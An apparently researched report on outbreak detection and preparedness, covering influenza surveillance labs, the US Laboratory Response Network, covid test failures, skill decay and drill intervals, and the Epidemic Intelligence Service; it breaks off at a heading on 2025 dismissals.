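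The boy's clinic swabbed him for a trial of a new diagnostic device. The device detected influenza A but none of the human subtypes it could recognise. Under the trial's protocol, the sample went to a reference laboratory at the Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin, which confirmed influenza A on 10 April, and then to the Wisconsin state laboratory, which passed it to CDC. By CDC's account, it received the sample on 14 April and identified a swine H1N1 virus. Some later accounts give 15 April.

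The girl had gone to a clinic that took part in a surveillance project on the Mexican border. The Naval Health Research Center in San Diego found a virus it could not subtype and sent it to CDC, which received and identified it on 17 April. The two viruses were closely related, and the children had no known connection, so the virus was probably passing between people.

Routine channels were only partly responsible for detecting the cases. Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013), in *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, conclude that the cases came to light only because of the Navy's research. A doctor would not normally have ordered detailed tests for a child with a mild fever. There were also too few cases, at the end of a normal flu season, to trigger the software that watches for unusual numbers of patients.

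The Navy projects combined emergency and everyday work. Both belonged to a military programme that tracks infections among service members and their families, as Burke, Vest and colleagues (2011) explain in *Department of Defense influenza and other respiratory disease surveillance*. Respiratory infections account for a quarter or more of illness in the US forces, so the military has its own reasons to study them. Congress gave the programme extra money to expand in 2006, after the avian flu scare.

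Once the Navy had the samples, the rest was close to routine. Laboratories knew where to send a virus they could not subtype, and CDC could identify it within a day. The viruses from these investigations also provided the seed strain for the pandemic vaccine.

Mexico's national laboratory had already found unsubtypable viruses from several states by 7 April, but it had no test for the new strain, so on 17 April its director asked the laboratory's Canadian counterpart for help. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States identified the same virus in Mexican samples. This suggests that the world would have learned of the virus soon afterwards even without the California research, although knowing the California strain must have made the Mexican one easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a faster response to the California samples could have brought the global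 alert forward by about a week, too little to contain the virus.

Demand for tests then rose sharply. By Zhang and colleagues' count, US laboratories that report to the national flu surveillance system received 4,219 specimens in the week ending 25 April and 14,330 the next week, a surge ratio of 3.4. These laboratories already tested for flu every day.

### The Missouri case in 2024

Routine testing had a clearer success in Missouri in 2024. An adult with other medical conditions went into hospital on 22 August and tested positive for influenza A. The state's public health laboratory checked the subtype of a specimen as part of normal flu surveillance, and the result pointed to H5, the bird flu subtype then spreading on dairy farms. The laboratory forwarded the specimen to CDC "per usual protocols" (CDC, 2024), and CDC confirmed the result on 5 September, two weeks after the patient's admission.

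Of the 15 human H5 bird flu cases in the US since 2022, one in Missouri was the first found by the general flu surveillance system, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' announcement *Human H5 bird flu case confirmed in Missouri*. Health officials had found all the others by testing people involved in animal outbreaks. The Missouri patient reported no exposure to animals, so officials running a programme aimed at farm workers would have had no reason to test this patient.

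Much of the investigation remained after the case was found. CDC could not recover live virus from the specimen and obtained only partial sequences of the two main surface genes, according to *Impact of naturally occurring hemagglutinin substitutions on antigenicity and fitness*. Its scientists had to build viruses with the same mutations to test people's blood for antibodies. Those tests pointed to infection in the patient and one household contact, but investigators never found the source.

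Routine surveillance also catches few such cases. *One confirmed and one potential human case of influenza A(H5N1)* reports six H5 positives among 204,843 specimens by August 2025, when the United States had confirmed 70 human cases. American laboratories subtype only some of their influenza A samples, and routine surveillance may test for H5 only when a sample matches no seasonal subtype. Targeted testing finds more cases where officials already suspect the virus, but routine testing complements it because it can find a case where they don't.

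### Using the flu network for other viruses

When covid arrived, many countries already had a laboratory with PCR machines and trained staff, and clinics that sent it swabs. WHO reports that national influenza centres became the main hubs for covid testing. Nepal's became the country's first reference laboratory for the new virus in January 2020. The laboratories needed a new test but could use their existing equipment and much of their procedure.

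McCarron and colleagues found that, despite the extra work of covid testing, molecular flu testing in CDC-supported countries was 1.5 times higher in 2021 than in 2019. WHO's advice to test samples for both viruses probably helped, and donors' covid money may also explain some of the growth. Countries sent fewer flu viruses to the collaborating centres because little flu was circulating.

From 2016, WHO piloted a smaller extension of the flu network, in which laboratories in 14 countries tested for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious lung infections in infants. After covid, WHO discussed a permanent expansion called GISRS+, which would cover other respiratory viruses with pandemic potential. Getting countries to share samples would be harder than it is for flu. Only some of these viruses have a vaccine that needs regular updating, so countries would have less reason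 to send samples every week, and the 2011 sharing agreement covers only flu.

### Money and the US withdrawal from WHO

McCarron and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on whether routine work protects a laboratory's budget. CDC began supporting flu surveillance abroad in 2004 and planned to reduce its grants after about ten years. Among countries that had received ten years of funding, the median grant fell from $300,000 in 2013 to $50,000 in 2021, while the median number of specimens tested barely changed, from 3,247 to 3,051. CDC's cost per specimen fell from $92 to $16, mostly because others were paying for more of the testing.

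That is good but not conclusive evidence that governments will take over laboratories they find useful. The study covers countries that were still receiving some CDC money, other donors helped, and the surge in covid funding came near the end. The paper's authors also work for CDC and WHO, which run the programme. Still, the laboratories kept working through years of planned cuts to what had been a major source of support.

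After President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO in January 2025, CDC stopped reporting flu data to FluNet. CIDRAP reported that WHO had heard nothing from the agency since 24 January, although the United States still reported human infections with new flu viruses. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, warned that the break could delay vaccines and weaken the response to a pandemic.

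UNMC's *US participating in influenza vaccine meeting* (2026) reports that the US withdrawal from WHO became official in January 2026. American experts still joined the next strain meeting by video in February, and Michigan Public's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026) still listed CDC among the seven collaborating centres. The US vaccine industry also kept to its usual schedule. S K and Mahatole's *Les experts consultatifs de la FDA américaine recommandent les souches du vaccin* reports that advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously on 1 October 2026 on strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 vaccine.

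Virus sharing was disrupted more than the meetings were. Michigan Public (2025) reported that countries were sharing fewer samples, though WHO would not say by how much. Former CDC official Demetre Daskalakis worried that countries would hesitate to share data with an agency whose government had left WHO. CDC normally receives thousands of foreign samples and about a dozen candidate vaccine viruses from the network, so a lasting break would leave it less prepared for a pandemic. In February 2026, WHO's Maria Van Kerkhove described a "slight dip" in global sample sharing after funding problems and said that shipments had resumed. The need for a vaccine every year has so far kept the United States participating, but it does not guarantee the steady exchange that early warning requires.

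### The Laboratory Response Network

The United States has another laboratory network, which it designed for emergencies from the beginning. CDC, the FBI and the Association of Public Health Laboratories founded the Laboratory Response Network in 1999 to detect biological attacks. It has three tiers:

- Sentinel laboratories, mostly in hospitals, number in the thousands. They test ordinary patients, learn to recognise suspicious bacteria and pass on whatever they cannot rule out.
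- Reference laboratories, of which there are more than 100, confirm the result with tests and materials from CDC. Most are state and local public health laboratories that also test for flu, food poisoning and other everyday problems.
- National laboratories, including those of CDC and the army, identify exact strains and handle the most dangerous organisms.

The Laboratory Response Network had its first real emergency in October 2001, after somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores. A Florida hospital found suspicious bacteria in a patient's spinal fluid during its everyday work. The state laboratory was able to identify the bacteria as anthrax because CDC had already given it the tests and training.

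The anthrax attacks made 22 people ill, five of whom died, but the network tested about 125,000 samples, or more than 5,000 for each patient. CDC estimated that this took over a million separate tests. Many samples were dust, letters or swabs from buildings, which hospital laboratories seldom handle. They also needed secure storage and careful records, because they might be evidence in a criminal case. New York City's laboratory was nearly overwhelmed and needed staff from CDC and the military. The laboratories had the right test for anthrax, but their routine work had not prepared them for the number or type of samples.

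The network worked well in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a relative of smallpox. To prepare for a smallpox attack, CDC had supplied laboratories with an FDA-cleared test for orthopoxviruses other than smallpox. The test could not distinguish mpox from some related viruses, but those were so rare in the United States that a positive result was enough to start treatment and contact tracing. When a suspected case appeared in Massachusetts in May, the state laboratory could test at once, and CDC confirmed mpox the next day.

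The network could initially run about 6,000 tests a week, and 10,000 by the end of June. In July, five commercial laboratory companies joined, and national capacity rose to about 80,000 a week. But *Rapid Diagnostic Testing for Response to the Monkeypox Outbreak* (Aden and colleagues, 2022), a CDC report, reports that only 2,009 specimens were tested between 17 May and 30 June, about 300 a week, or 5 percent of the original capacity.

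Doctors still complained of a shortage of tests, because they often needed a health department's permission and had to use an unfamiliar procedure. The commercial companies already collected samples from clinics every day, so a doctor could order an mpox test the same way as a cholesterol test. In this case, the companies' routine connections with doctors probably mattered more than their extra machines.

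### The failed covid test kits of 2020

Two years earlier, many of the same public laboratories could not test for covid during most of February. CDC had designed a test within weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA authorised it on 4 February 2020, and CDC sent kits to about 100 laboratories. Laboratories check a new kit on known samples before using it on patients, and many found that theirs gave positive results on samples that contained no virus.

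The test was designed to detect three stretches of the virus's genes. CDC scientists later traced the failure to contamination in one set of ingredients and a design flaw in another, whose parts could stick to each other and produce a false signal. In a 2023 report, the health department's inspector general blamed weak internal controls at CDC. On 26 February 2020, officials allowed laboratories to leave out the set with the design flaw, and those whose remaining sets worked could finally start testing.

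A single fault did so much damage because the laboratories had no alternative test. Under the emergency declaration, they needed FDA authorisation to use their own tests, and few could get it quickly. A German group had published another test in January, but US public health laboratories had no authorised version. The FDA relaxed its rule on 29 February. Meanwhile, a flu research project in Seattle tested its samples for covid without waiting for approval and found a teenager who had caught the virus locally. As in 2009, a study collecting swabs for another purpose found a case that the official system had missed.

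Tests remained scarce even after a working kit was available. In March, laboratories ran low on swabs and on the chemicals that extract genetic material from them, partly because CDC's instructions named only a few approved products and everyone was trying to buy the same ones. A planner who counted only machines and staff would not have foreseen these shortages.

The main difference between 2020 and 2022 was the test. For mpox, the laboratories had a test that regulators had cleared and staff had tried before the outbreak. For covid, CDC had to invent, manufacture and check a test while the virus was already spreading. State laboratories had enough skill from daily testing to notice that the kits were faulty, but daily testing could not supply a replacement. A government can't prepare a specific test for an unknown virus, but it can prepare to make one in more than one place, agree in advance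 on how regulators will approve alternatives, have a second laboratory check the first batch, and let laboratories choose between suppliers.

Routine work has not protected the network's emergency funding well. The main federal grant for state and local health preparedness, which supports many of its laboratories, fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2020, without adjusting for inflation. The grant also covers many other things, so this decline does not show how much laboratory funding was cut. The laboratories survived because states still needed them to test for flu and food poisoning, but money for routine testing does not necessarily pay for spare staff or an emergency stockpile.

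### Laboratories that only tested for covid

Some governments built large new laboratories for covid instead. In November 2020, the British government announced two "megalabs", each meant to process up to 300,000 samples a day. It later dropped the one planned for Scotland. The other, the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa, opened in summer 2021. By spring 2022, England had ended free testing for most people. The laboratory stopped work in January 2023, and the UK Health Security Agency later put it up for sale.

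The government had intended the laboratory to have an everyday role. When it first announced the megalabs, it called them a permanent part of the country's diagnostics industry and mentioned cancer and heart disease as possible uses. But hospitals already had laboratories for that work, and a laboratory that processes one kind of swab in huge numbers cannot easily take over their varied samples. The megalab would have needed different equipment and staff, as well as contracts with hospitals, before covid testing ended.

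California had a similar experience with a laboratory in Valencia that PerkinElmer ran for the state. It opened in autumn 2020, and the state ended the contract in spring 2022. Such laboratories' budgets depended entirely on mass covid testing, and once that stopped, no hospital or clinic relied on them enough to keep them open. Closing them may still have been reasonable, since keeping hundreds of thousands of daily tests available would have been expensive and the next virus might need a different kind of sample.

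## How fast skills fade, and what drills can replace

Because their staff ran similar tests every day, state laboratories could tell in 2020 that CDC's covid test kits were faulty. Other emergency tasks get no such daily practice, and people gradually lose skills they do not use, which psychologists call skill decay. They measure it by training people and testing them again after a period without practice, called the retention interval. Overlearning is practice that continues after a trainee can do the task. Someone who needs ten attempts to get it right and then makes five more has done 50 percent overlearning.

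### What the experiments found

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on 8,719 people, mostly from laboratory experiments. It measured skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. People tested on the day of training had lost nothing. The average loss was about 1.0 standard deviation after one to seven days and about 1.3 after more than a year. After a loss of 1.3, the average person does worse than about 90 percent of newly trained people.

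The losses do not grow steadily in between, probably because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. They were 0.65 at one to three months and 1.4 at three to six months. The estimate for more than a year rests on only three results.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) had far more data, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covered only skills that involve physical movement, such as surgery or resuscitation. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed by 0.06. At those rates, people lose half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The table shows how much of the gain is left, and comes from an earlier version of the work, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023).

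| Months without practice | Accuracy | Speed | Speed and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |

After nine months without practice, staff may therefore still work at a reassuring pace but make many more mistakes. The columns are not strictly comparable, though, because they come from different mixes of tasks.

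These are averages over very different skills. In Tatel's data, the length of the gap explained only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy loss, and only 6 percent of the retention intervals were longer than six months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which combined 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time. The figures are good enough for a first guess at how often to practise, but an organisation would have to check that guess against its own staff's performance.

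The true losses may also be larger than measured, because many experimenters averaged several attempts at the final test, and people relearn quickly once they start. This matters less for a reservist, who may get a week of refresher training before deployment, than for a nurse at a cardiac arrest, who has to get the first minute right.

### Which skills fade fastest

Skill at mental tasks fades faster than skill at physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on tasks that depend on problem solving and decisions, and by 0.75 on tasks that depend on strength or coordination. The loss was three times as large when researchers scored accuracy instead of speed.

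Other differences are less certain. Earlier reviewers thought that fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight checks, fade faster than continuous tasks such as steering. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, but their continuous tasks included many more mental ones. Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because complex tasks take more effort to learn. Many of the simple tasks were also artificial laboratory exercises, which people forget faster.

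Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the best protection against skill decay. Arthur and colleagues found little benefit, but only 30 of their results included any information about overlearning, and the amount of extra practice varied little.

The evidence for occasional practice is stronger. In Tatel's data, people who had some chance to perform the task during the gap lost accuracy more slowly than those who had none, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. That difference is most of the average monthly loss, although it comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways. People who practised in spaced sessions also outperformed those who practised all at once, by 0.46 standard deviations across 63 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999). Four short sessions a year are therefore probably better than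 one long training day.

### Resuscitation

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) is a useful test because its steps are standard and a sensor in a manikin can measure performance. Estimates of how soon the skill fades vary widely. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites one study that found a significant decline six weeks after training. Another tested 205 medical students and found that they retained 90 percent after one month, 74 percent after 18 months and 62 percent after 30 months. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how researchers define good performance, since someone can remember every step and still press too lightly.

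Short, frequent practice slows the decline. *Advanced Clinical Neonatal Nursing Students' Transfer of Performance* describes work by Anderson and colleagues, who found that nurses who trained briefly every month performed better than those who trained every three, six or twelve months. A review of CPR on children, *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, concludes that as little as two minutes of practice a month may help.

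The best training interval is still in dispute. In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) found no difference between training every three months and every six, and suggest that six may be sufficient. Average scores for chest compression depth rose from 60 percent at the start to 83 percent with the shorter interval and 75 percent with the longer one. The margins of error overlap, which doesn't rule out a real advantage for three months. Frequent sessions also cost more and, according to the review of CPR on children, many people drop out of them.

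### Flying a jumbo jet by hand

Airline pilots fly constantly, but computers now do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells pilots which control movements to make.)

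The pilots' manual flying skills had faded little. Flying without either aid, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments during arrival and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five.

The pilots did much worse when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them still practised. Seven of the 16 were off by two nautical miles or more when judging where to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

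The researchers also switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and fed them false readings. All 16 noticed when the airspeed readings went wrong, but 15 still followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times before they solved the problem.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure decay directly. But their results fit a classic experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. Those pilots could still handle the controls but were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position.

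The 623 hours are a warning for anyone who relies on routine work to maintain skills. The pilots were supposed to follow and check the computer's navigation, which should have kept them in practice. Those whose thoughts wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors. Wandering attention may have eroded their skills over the years or simply distracted them that day, but either way, supervising a machine is a poor substitute for doing the task.

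### Four kinds of exercise

Drills can cover tasks that routine work leaves out, but the word "exercise" covers anything from a meeting to a full deployment.

| Type | What people do | What it practises | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | Talk through an imagined emergency | Decisions, roles and conflicts between plans | Physical work and most time pressure |
| Functional drill | Carry out their own part, such as calling in staff or processing dummy samples | Procedures and handovers | Outside organisations and long duration |
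| Simulator | Perform the task on equipment that imitates the real thing | Hand skills and diagnosis, including dangerous failures | Anything the designers did not think of |
| Live operation | Respond to a real event, usually a smaller one | The whole chain, including outsiders | Tasks and volumes that the event does not require |

A good drill can reproduce a procedure, its equipment and some of its time pressure. Surprise is harder to reproduce because most organisations announce their exercises in advance, although a government can call up capacity without warning. Information in a drill also tends to be clearer than in a real emergency, because the organisers know the answer and players know that each message is there for a reason. Casner and colleagues avoided both problems by concealing the faults, and their pilots' difficulties came mostly from contradictory readings.

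Drills often leave out people from outside the organisation too. A table-top exercise could have missed the regulatory delays and swab shortages of early 2020 if the players had assumed that the test would work and the supplies would arrive. Such assumptions are harder to maintain when the actual supplier and the lawyer who would draft the emergency order take part.

The fatigue and duration of a real emergency are expensive to reproduce in a drill. An exercise may last a day, while a pandemic response goes on for months. People in a drill also don't have to cancel real patients' tests or defend a costly false alarm, so they may find it much easier to give an order than they would in an emergency.

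Realism affects how much people remember. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 2.07 standard deviations when the final test conditions differed from those in training, compared with 0.94 when they were the same. Only four of their results involved different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Do drills improve the real response?

There is strong evidence that drills improve performance in later drills, but only weak evidence that they improve performance in emergencies. CPR is among the most studied emergency skills, yet the review of CPR on children could not directly link better scores on manikins to better outcomes for patients. *Effects of deliberate practice at different training frequencies on long-term retention* notes that nurses and other health workers often fall short of CPR standards despite mandatory training. The training may be too infrequent, or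 skill on a manikin may not fully carry over to a patient.

Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. Seven pilots are too few to settle the question, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, changing the scenario every time may help.

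Evidence about whole organisations is harder to get. Large emergencies are rare, nobody assigns agencies at random to rehearse for them, and the agencies that rehearse most may also have more money and better managers. An exercise can also reveal problems that nobody then fixes. In 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise simulating a flu pandemic. Participants were unsure which federal agency was responsible for what, and the organisers concluded that the country could not make enough protective equipment. Both problems appeared again within months, during the Covid pandemic.

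### Why some skills need drills anyway

Routine work gives little practice with rare emergencies because it mostly repeats common cases. *Long-term Effect of Face-to-Face vs Virtual Reality Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Training* reports that only three of 188 people trained in CPR witnessed a cardiac arrest outside their work in the next six months. Even in US hospitals, cardiac arrests occur in at most about one in 100 admissions, so a new nurse may work for a long time before seeing one.

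Some emergencies are too dangerous to practise for real. No airline would feed false airspeed readings to pilots with passengers on board, but a simulator can do it several times in an afternoon. Outbreak investigators have more varied everyday work than most emergency staff, but even they seldom face a fast-moving pandemic.

This is a good reason to drill rare tasks, but not to replace routine work with drills. A laboratory that tests samples every day gets thousands of repetitions, with real deadlines and real mistakes, and no drill schedule could match that at a reasonable cost. Drills are best reserved for tasks that routine work does not include.

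### Setting a drill interval

A planner can start by listing the emergency tasks, naming the people who would do each one, and noting how often each person does it in routine work. Names are important because a laboratory may run a test every day while half of its emergency roster never uses the machine. Anyone who does a task at least monthly, without a computer or colleague taking over the difficult part, probably needs no separate drill for it.

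For the remaining physical tasks, Tatel's averages give a starting interval. The share of the training gain left after *t* months without practice is roughly:

share left = 1 − (*a* + *b* × *t*) / *G*

Here *G* is the gain from training, *a* is the loss that appears almost at once and *b* is the further loss each month, all in standard deviations. For accuracy, *G* is 1.49, *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.08. If the planner wants people to keep at least 70 percent of the gain, the longest acceptable gap is (0.30 × 1.49 − 0.25) / 0.08, or about two and a half months. For speed, the same calculation gives about seven months. Raising the standard to 80 percent cuts the gap for accuracy to under three weeks.

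The formula does not cover purely mental tasks, since Tatel left them out. The four-month flying experiment suggests practising such tasks at least every three months. People who would have several days to refresh their skills before starting work can go longer between drills.

Suppose a state laboratory is preparing for an outbreak of a dangerous new virus, and considers three tasks.

| Task | Routine practice | Starting interval | Drill |
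|---|---|---|---|
| Running a PCR test and spotting a faulty result | Daily | None for regular staff; every two months for others on the emergency roster | A shift at the bench, with a faulty kit slipped in |
| Putting on protective equipment and packing a dangerous specimen | About twice a year | Every two months | Twenty minutes with a dummy specimen and an observer |
| Deciding which routine tests to stop, and switching the laboratory over | Never | Every three months | A one-hour table-top exercise with a new scenario each time, and one functional drill a year that includes suppliers and a lawyer |

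If the functional drill took a full working day, a manager who did both the packing and the decision drills would spend about 14 hours a year on them, or less than 1 percent of working time.

The laboratory should then adjust the intervals based on its own results. The observer scores each person's first attempt, before any reminder or warm-up, because that is closest to the conditions of an emergency. If most people pass comfortably several times in a row, the laboratory can try a longer gap. If first attempts are poor but second attempts are good, people still know the task but are practising it too rarely. If second attempts are also poor, they need proper retraining before more frequent drills will help.

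## Keeping outbreak investigators at work between epidemics

The US Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a corps of trainee epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through a population. EIS officers practise on real outbreaks, most of which are small but call for many of the same skills as an epidemic. Outbreak investigation is hard to practise in drills because the organisers have to invent the patients and the evidence.

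### Founding the corps

Alexander Langmuir became CDC's chief epidemiologist in 1949, when the agency was three years old and still small. He recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* that a year of intensive recruiting brought him two young doctors with no training in epidemiology.

Fear of biological warfare gave Langmuir a better argument for hiring epidemiologists. He had sat on a secret military committee on the subject since 1947, and he joined a civil defence committee soon after the Korean War began in June 1950. He argued that the country had too few epidemiologists for ordinary diseases and would need even more if there was the slightest chance of a biological attack. Officials agreed and authorised a programme to recruit and train them.

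The war also brought in recruits, because doctors faced a military draft from July 1951 and could meet their obligation by serving at CDC. That month, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta.

The corps won approval because of fears of an attack, but all of its money came from programmes against specific, ordinary diseases. Congress earmarked none for training. Officers' assignments depended on what funding was available. When funds for vaccination became available, for example, more officers went to state and local health departments.

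In October 1951, Langmuir and Andrews presented the new corps to the country's public health officials in a talk titled *Biological Warfare Defense*. About 40 years later, Langmuir wrote in the memo *Early publications on BW theory* that the talk had made the front page in San Francisco but had no permanent impact, and that the civil defence programme "atrophied to complete inanition". The corps also grew out of fear of biological warfare, but it worked on polio, hepatitis and hospital infections during the 1950s and survived.

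This comparison supports the claim that capacity lasts longer when people use it daily, but civil defence had other problems. Langmuir describes hostility from the army's medical leadership and apathy among doctors. The draft also gave the corps a steady flow of applicants, though recruitment held up fairly well after the draft ended in 1973. The corps took in 461 officers in the 1960s and 412 in the 1970s.

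### How a field investigation works

Epidemic Intelligence Service officers serve for two years, at CDC or in a state or local health department. They start with a course of about four weeks and learn the rest on the job. In the decade to 2014, CDC chose about 80 a year from more than 500 applicants (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*).

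Langmuir made emergency duty a condition of every posting. Officers were always on call, and their hosts had to expect CDC to take them away more than once a year. A state's request for help took priority over an officer's research. Some state health officers disliked these terms, but CDC rarely relaxed them. Hosts therefore knew in advance which work would stop in an emergency, something the flu vaccine industry has never settled.

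CDC calls a formal field investigation an Epi-Aid. According to CDC's *Requesting an Epi-Aid*, a state, local or tribal health authority, a foreign health ministry or a federal agency can ask for one. If CDC agrees, it sends at least one EIS officer and other experts, usually for one to three weeks. The requesting authority stays in charge.

The corps is of little use to a state that will not invite it. *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Thacker, Stroup and Sencer, 2011) found that six states and the District of Columbia asked for no Epi-Aids between 1946 and 1955. One was New York, then the most populous state, whose health officer reportedly said he did not want "any of Langmuir's storm troopers". Every state made at least one request in each later decade.

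Brachman and Thacker, in *Evolution of Epidemic Investigations and Field Epidemiology during the MMWR Era*, list 14 steps in an investigation, which come down to these:

1. Check that there really is an outbreak, by comparing the reports with the usual number of cases, and confirm the diagnosis.
2. Write a case definition, which sets out who counts as a patient.
3. Count the cases and sort them by time, place and type of person.
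4. Form a hypothesis about the cause and test it, often by comparing patients with similar people who stayed well.
5. Introduce control measures and watch whether new cases fall.
6. Improve surveillance, write a report and plan further studies.

When speed matters, investigators can act on early evidence before they finish their interviews. In 1961, hepatitis A broke out in Pascagoula, Mississippi, where a company built nuclear submarines for the navy. The investigator telephoned some of the patients and an equal number of healthy people. By the end of the first day, their answers pointed strongly to raw shellfish. Officials warned the public before he had interviewed everyone, and the remaining interviews confirmed the cause.

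Early conclusions can also be wrong. In 2008, investigators first blamed tomatoes for a *Salmonella* outbreak that infected about 1,400 people. They later identified jalapeño and serrano peppers as the main source.

### What the corps investigates

Thacker and colleagues counted 4,484 Epi-Aids over 60 years.

| Period | Epi-Aids | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–1955 | 136 | Polio, diphtheria, hepatitis |
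| 1956–1965 | 500 | Botulism, birth defects, heat exhaustion in a factory |
| 1966–1975 | 1,077 | Leukaemia clusters, Lassa fever, heroin deaths |
| 1976–1985 | 1,018 | Ebola, the first AIDS cases, deaths linked to a liquid protein diet |
| 1986–1995 | 907 | Cholera in Peru, heat waves, school violence |
| 1996–2005 | 846 | West Nile virus, SARS, deaths of migrants on the Mexican border |

One suggested explanation for the fall in requests for CDC epidemic-assistance investigations (Epi-Aids) in the last decade is that state and local health departments had become more capable and more officers were already working in the field. Coronado and colleagues counted another 807 Epi-Aids from 2005 to 2014, of which 78 percent concerned infectious disease and 20 percent were abroad.

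The 698 officers in that later count made 1,522 Epi-Aid trips, or about 2.2 each. That is roughly one a year, which is not much practice because people quickly lose skills they do not use. Officers get more practice from local outbreaks that never lead to a formal request, but it is unclear how many of those there are. Coronado and colleagues report 600 to 800 field investigations a year outside the Epi-Aid system, apparently including some by other CDC staff. Brachman and Thacker put the officers' state-based investigations at about 5,000 in 50 years, or only 100 a year.

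### Legionnaires' disease

In July 1976, the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, held a convention at a Philadelphia hotel, and many attendees came down with pneumonia. Investigators began as usual with a case definition, which covered only people who had been inside the hotel. Some patients with the same illness had not been inside, so the team recorded them separately as "Broad Street pneumonia", after the street outside.

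In January 1977, CDC's laboratory identified the cause as a previously unknown bacterium. A new blood test then showed that the Broad Street patients had the same disease, and investigators added them to the total. If the team had discarded these cases, it would have underestimated how far the bacterium had spread.

The discovery also explained three older outbreaks. Thacker and colleagues report that CDC had investigated illness at a Minnesota meat-packing plant in 1957, a Washington hospital in 1965 and a health department in Pontiac, Michigan, in the late 1960s. In Pontiac, the investigators fell ill too and traced the problem to the air conditioning, but could not identify the cause. Investigators were good at working out who was at risk and where, but for almost 20 years fieldwork had not been enough to find the bacterium.

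### Flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The 2009 flu pandemic does not seem to have displaced many of the corps's other investigations. Coronado and colleagues counted 104 Epi-Aids that year, the most in their ten-year period, and 28 of them were for the pandemic. The other 76 were close to the usual annual total of about 80. However, the six largest pandemic investigations alone used 72 of the corps's roughly 160 officers, and these figures do not show what work officers left undone at their regular posts.

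The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was much too large for the corps to handle alone. In 2014, 46 officers took part in eight Epi-Aids in four West African countries and two US states. By November 2015, about 2,000 CDC staff and EIS officers had made more than 2,500 trips for the response. Other officers travelled outside the Epi-Aid system, but even the whole corps would have been a small part of that workforce, so most of the extra staff had to come from the rest of CDC.

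Former officers may add more capacity than current ones. Langmuir notes that the director of the global smallpox eradication programme and many of his senior staff came from the EIS. By 1980, the corps had 979 graduates, of whom 267 worked for federal, state or local government. Langmuir considered the other 712 a reserve and predicted that the "vast majority" would answer a call in a national disaster. CDC usually paid graduates' expenses to attend its annual conference, partly so that they would stay in touch and know each other in an emergency. But Langmuir describes no trial call-up, and many of the 712 had jobs they might have found hard to leave.

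### Similar programmes abroad

CDC began helping other countries set up field epidemiology training programmes in 1980, starting with Thailand. Trainees work for their health ministry and investigate local outbreaks under supervision, much like EIS officers. About three decades later, Infection Control Today reported that CDC had trained more than 3,000 epidemiologists through its international work and was helping to launch a training centre in Shanghai.

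Evaluations of these programmes tend to count activities. In Uganda, 31 fellows completed 153 projects in three years, including 60 outbreak investigations, according to *Strengthening Global Health Security Through Africa's First Absolute Post-Master's Fellowship Program*. The fellows gained relevant practice with diseases such as cholera, anthrax and viral haemorrhagic fevers, but the totals do not show whether Uganda found outbreaks sooner or had fewer deaths as a result. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the time from first case to response before and after fellows arrived in a district, or between districts with and without them.

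When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in 2014, the Nigerian government used people from its field epidemiology programme, along with an emergency centre built for polio, to trace almost 900 contacts. Nigeria stopped the outbreak after 20 cases. The trained investigators probably helped a great deal, but one success is not enough to separate their contribution from that of the polio centre.

### The dismissals of 2025

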